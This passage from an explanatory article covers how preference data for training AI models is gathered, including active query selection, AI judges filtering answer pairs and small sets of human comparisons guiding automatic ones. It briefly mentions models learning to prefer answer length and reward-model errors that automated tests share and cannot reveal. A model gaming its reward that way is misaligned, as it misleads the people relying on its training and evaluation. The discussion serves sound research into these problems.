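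The advantage was less consistent with few questions. In a maze, PB² scored 146 after 20 questions, compared with 111 for the best rival, but after eight questions it scored 19, below all four rivals. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results varied widely.

The simulated teacher also confuses clips with similar rewards, whereas a person may confuse clips that look alike. Driss and colleagues therefore show that varied policies help when answers about clips with similar rewards are unreliable, but not that people find the clips easier to judge. Three or four policies worked best, but every question was still a choice between two clips, so this result concerns the number of policies that produce the clips, not the number of clips in each question.

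### What AI judges do and what people still do

In many recent projects, another AI model compares the outputs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model released in October 2026, whose developers had an AI judge score most candidate answers from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and kept these pairs only if the better answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, in line with the evidence that a pair needs both a good answer and a clear difference. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not just learn to prefer a certain length.

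When an AI judge compares the outputs, computation limits the set size, rather than fatigue. Comparing every pair among eight outputs takes 28 calls to the judge. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a model that ranks all the outputs in one call. *TaP* (2025) uses more computation to get more precise labels, with at least five language models comparing each pair.

Other projects use a small number of human comparisons to guide many automatic ones. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), several people compare the same two responses to a prompt, mark whether each one leaks private information or leaves out something necessary, and explain their choice. An AI judge given these notes, or a reward model trained on them, then compares every pair in a group of K new responses. Each response's reward is its average margin over the other K−1. K can increase without people having to compare more than two responses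 at a time.

This arrangement works only if the judge can apply what people meant. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared scientists' ratings of AI-written research hypotheses with the preferences of AI judges. All three judges sometimes did worse than chance at matching the scientists. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but adding more comparisons by the tested judges would only have repeated their errors. The researchers instead trained reward models on the scientists' ratings.

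AI models often do the final testing as well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) had newly trained reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then used two existing reward models to score the picks. This is a good test of whether a reward model can choose well from a set, but it can't reveal mistakes that the new and existing models share. People need to compare at least some of the outputs themselves to find those mistakes.

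Most of these descriptions come from academic and open projects, and the largest AI companies may divide the work differently.
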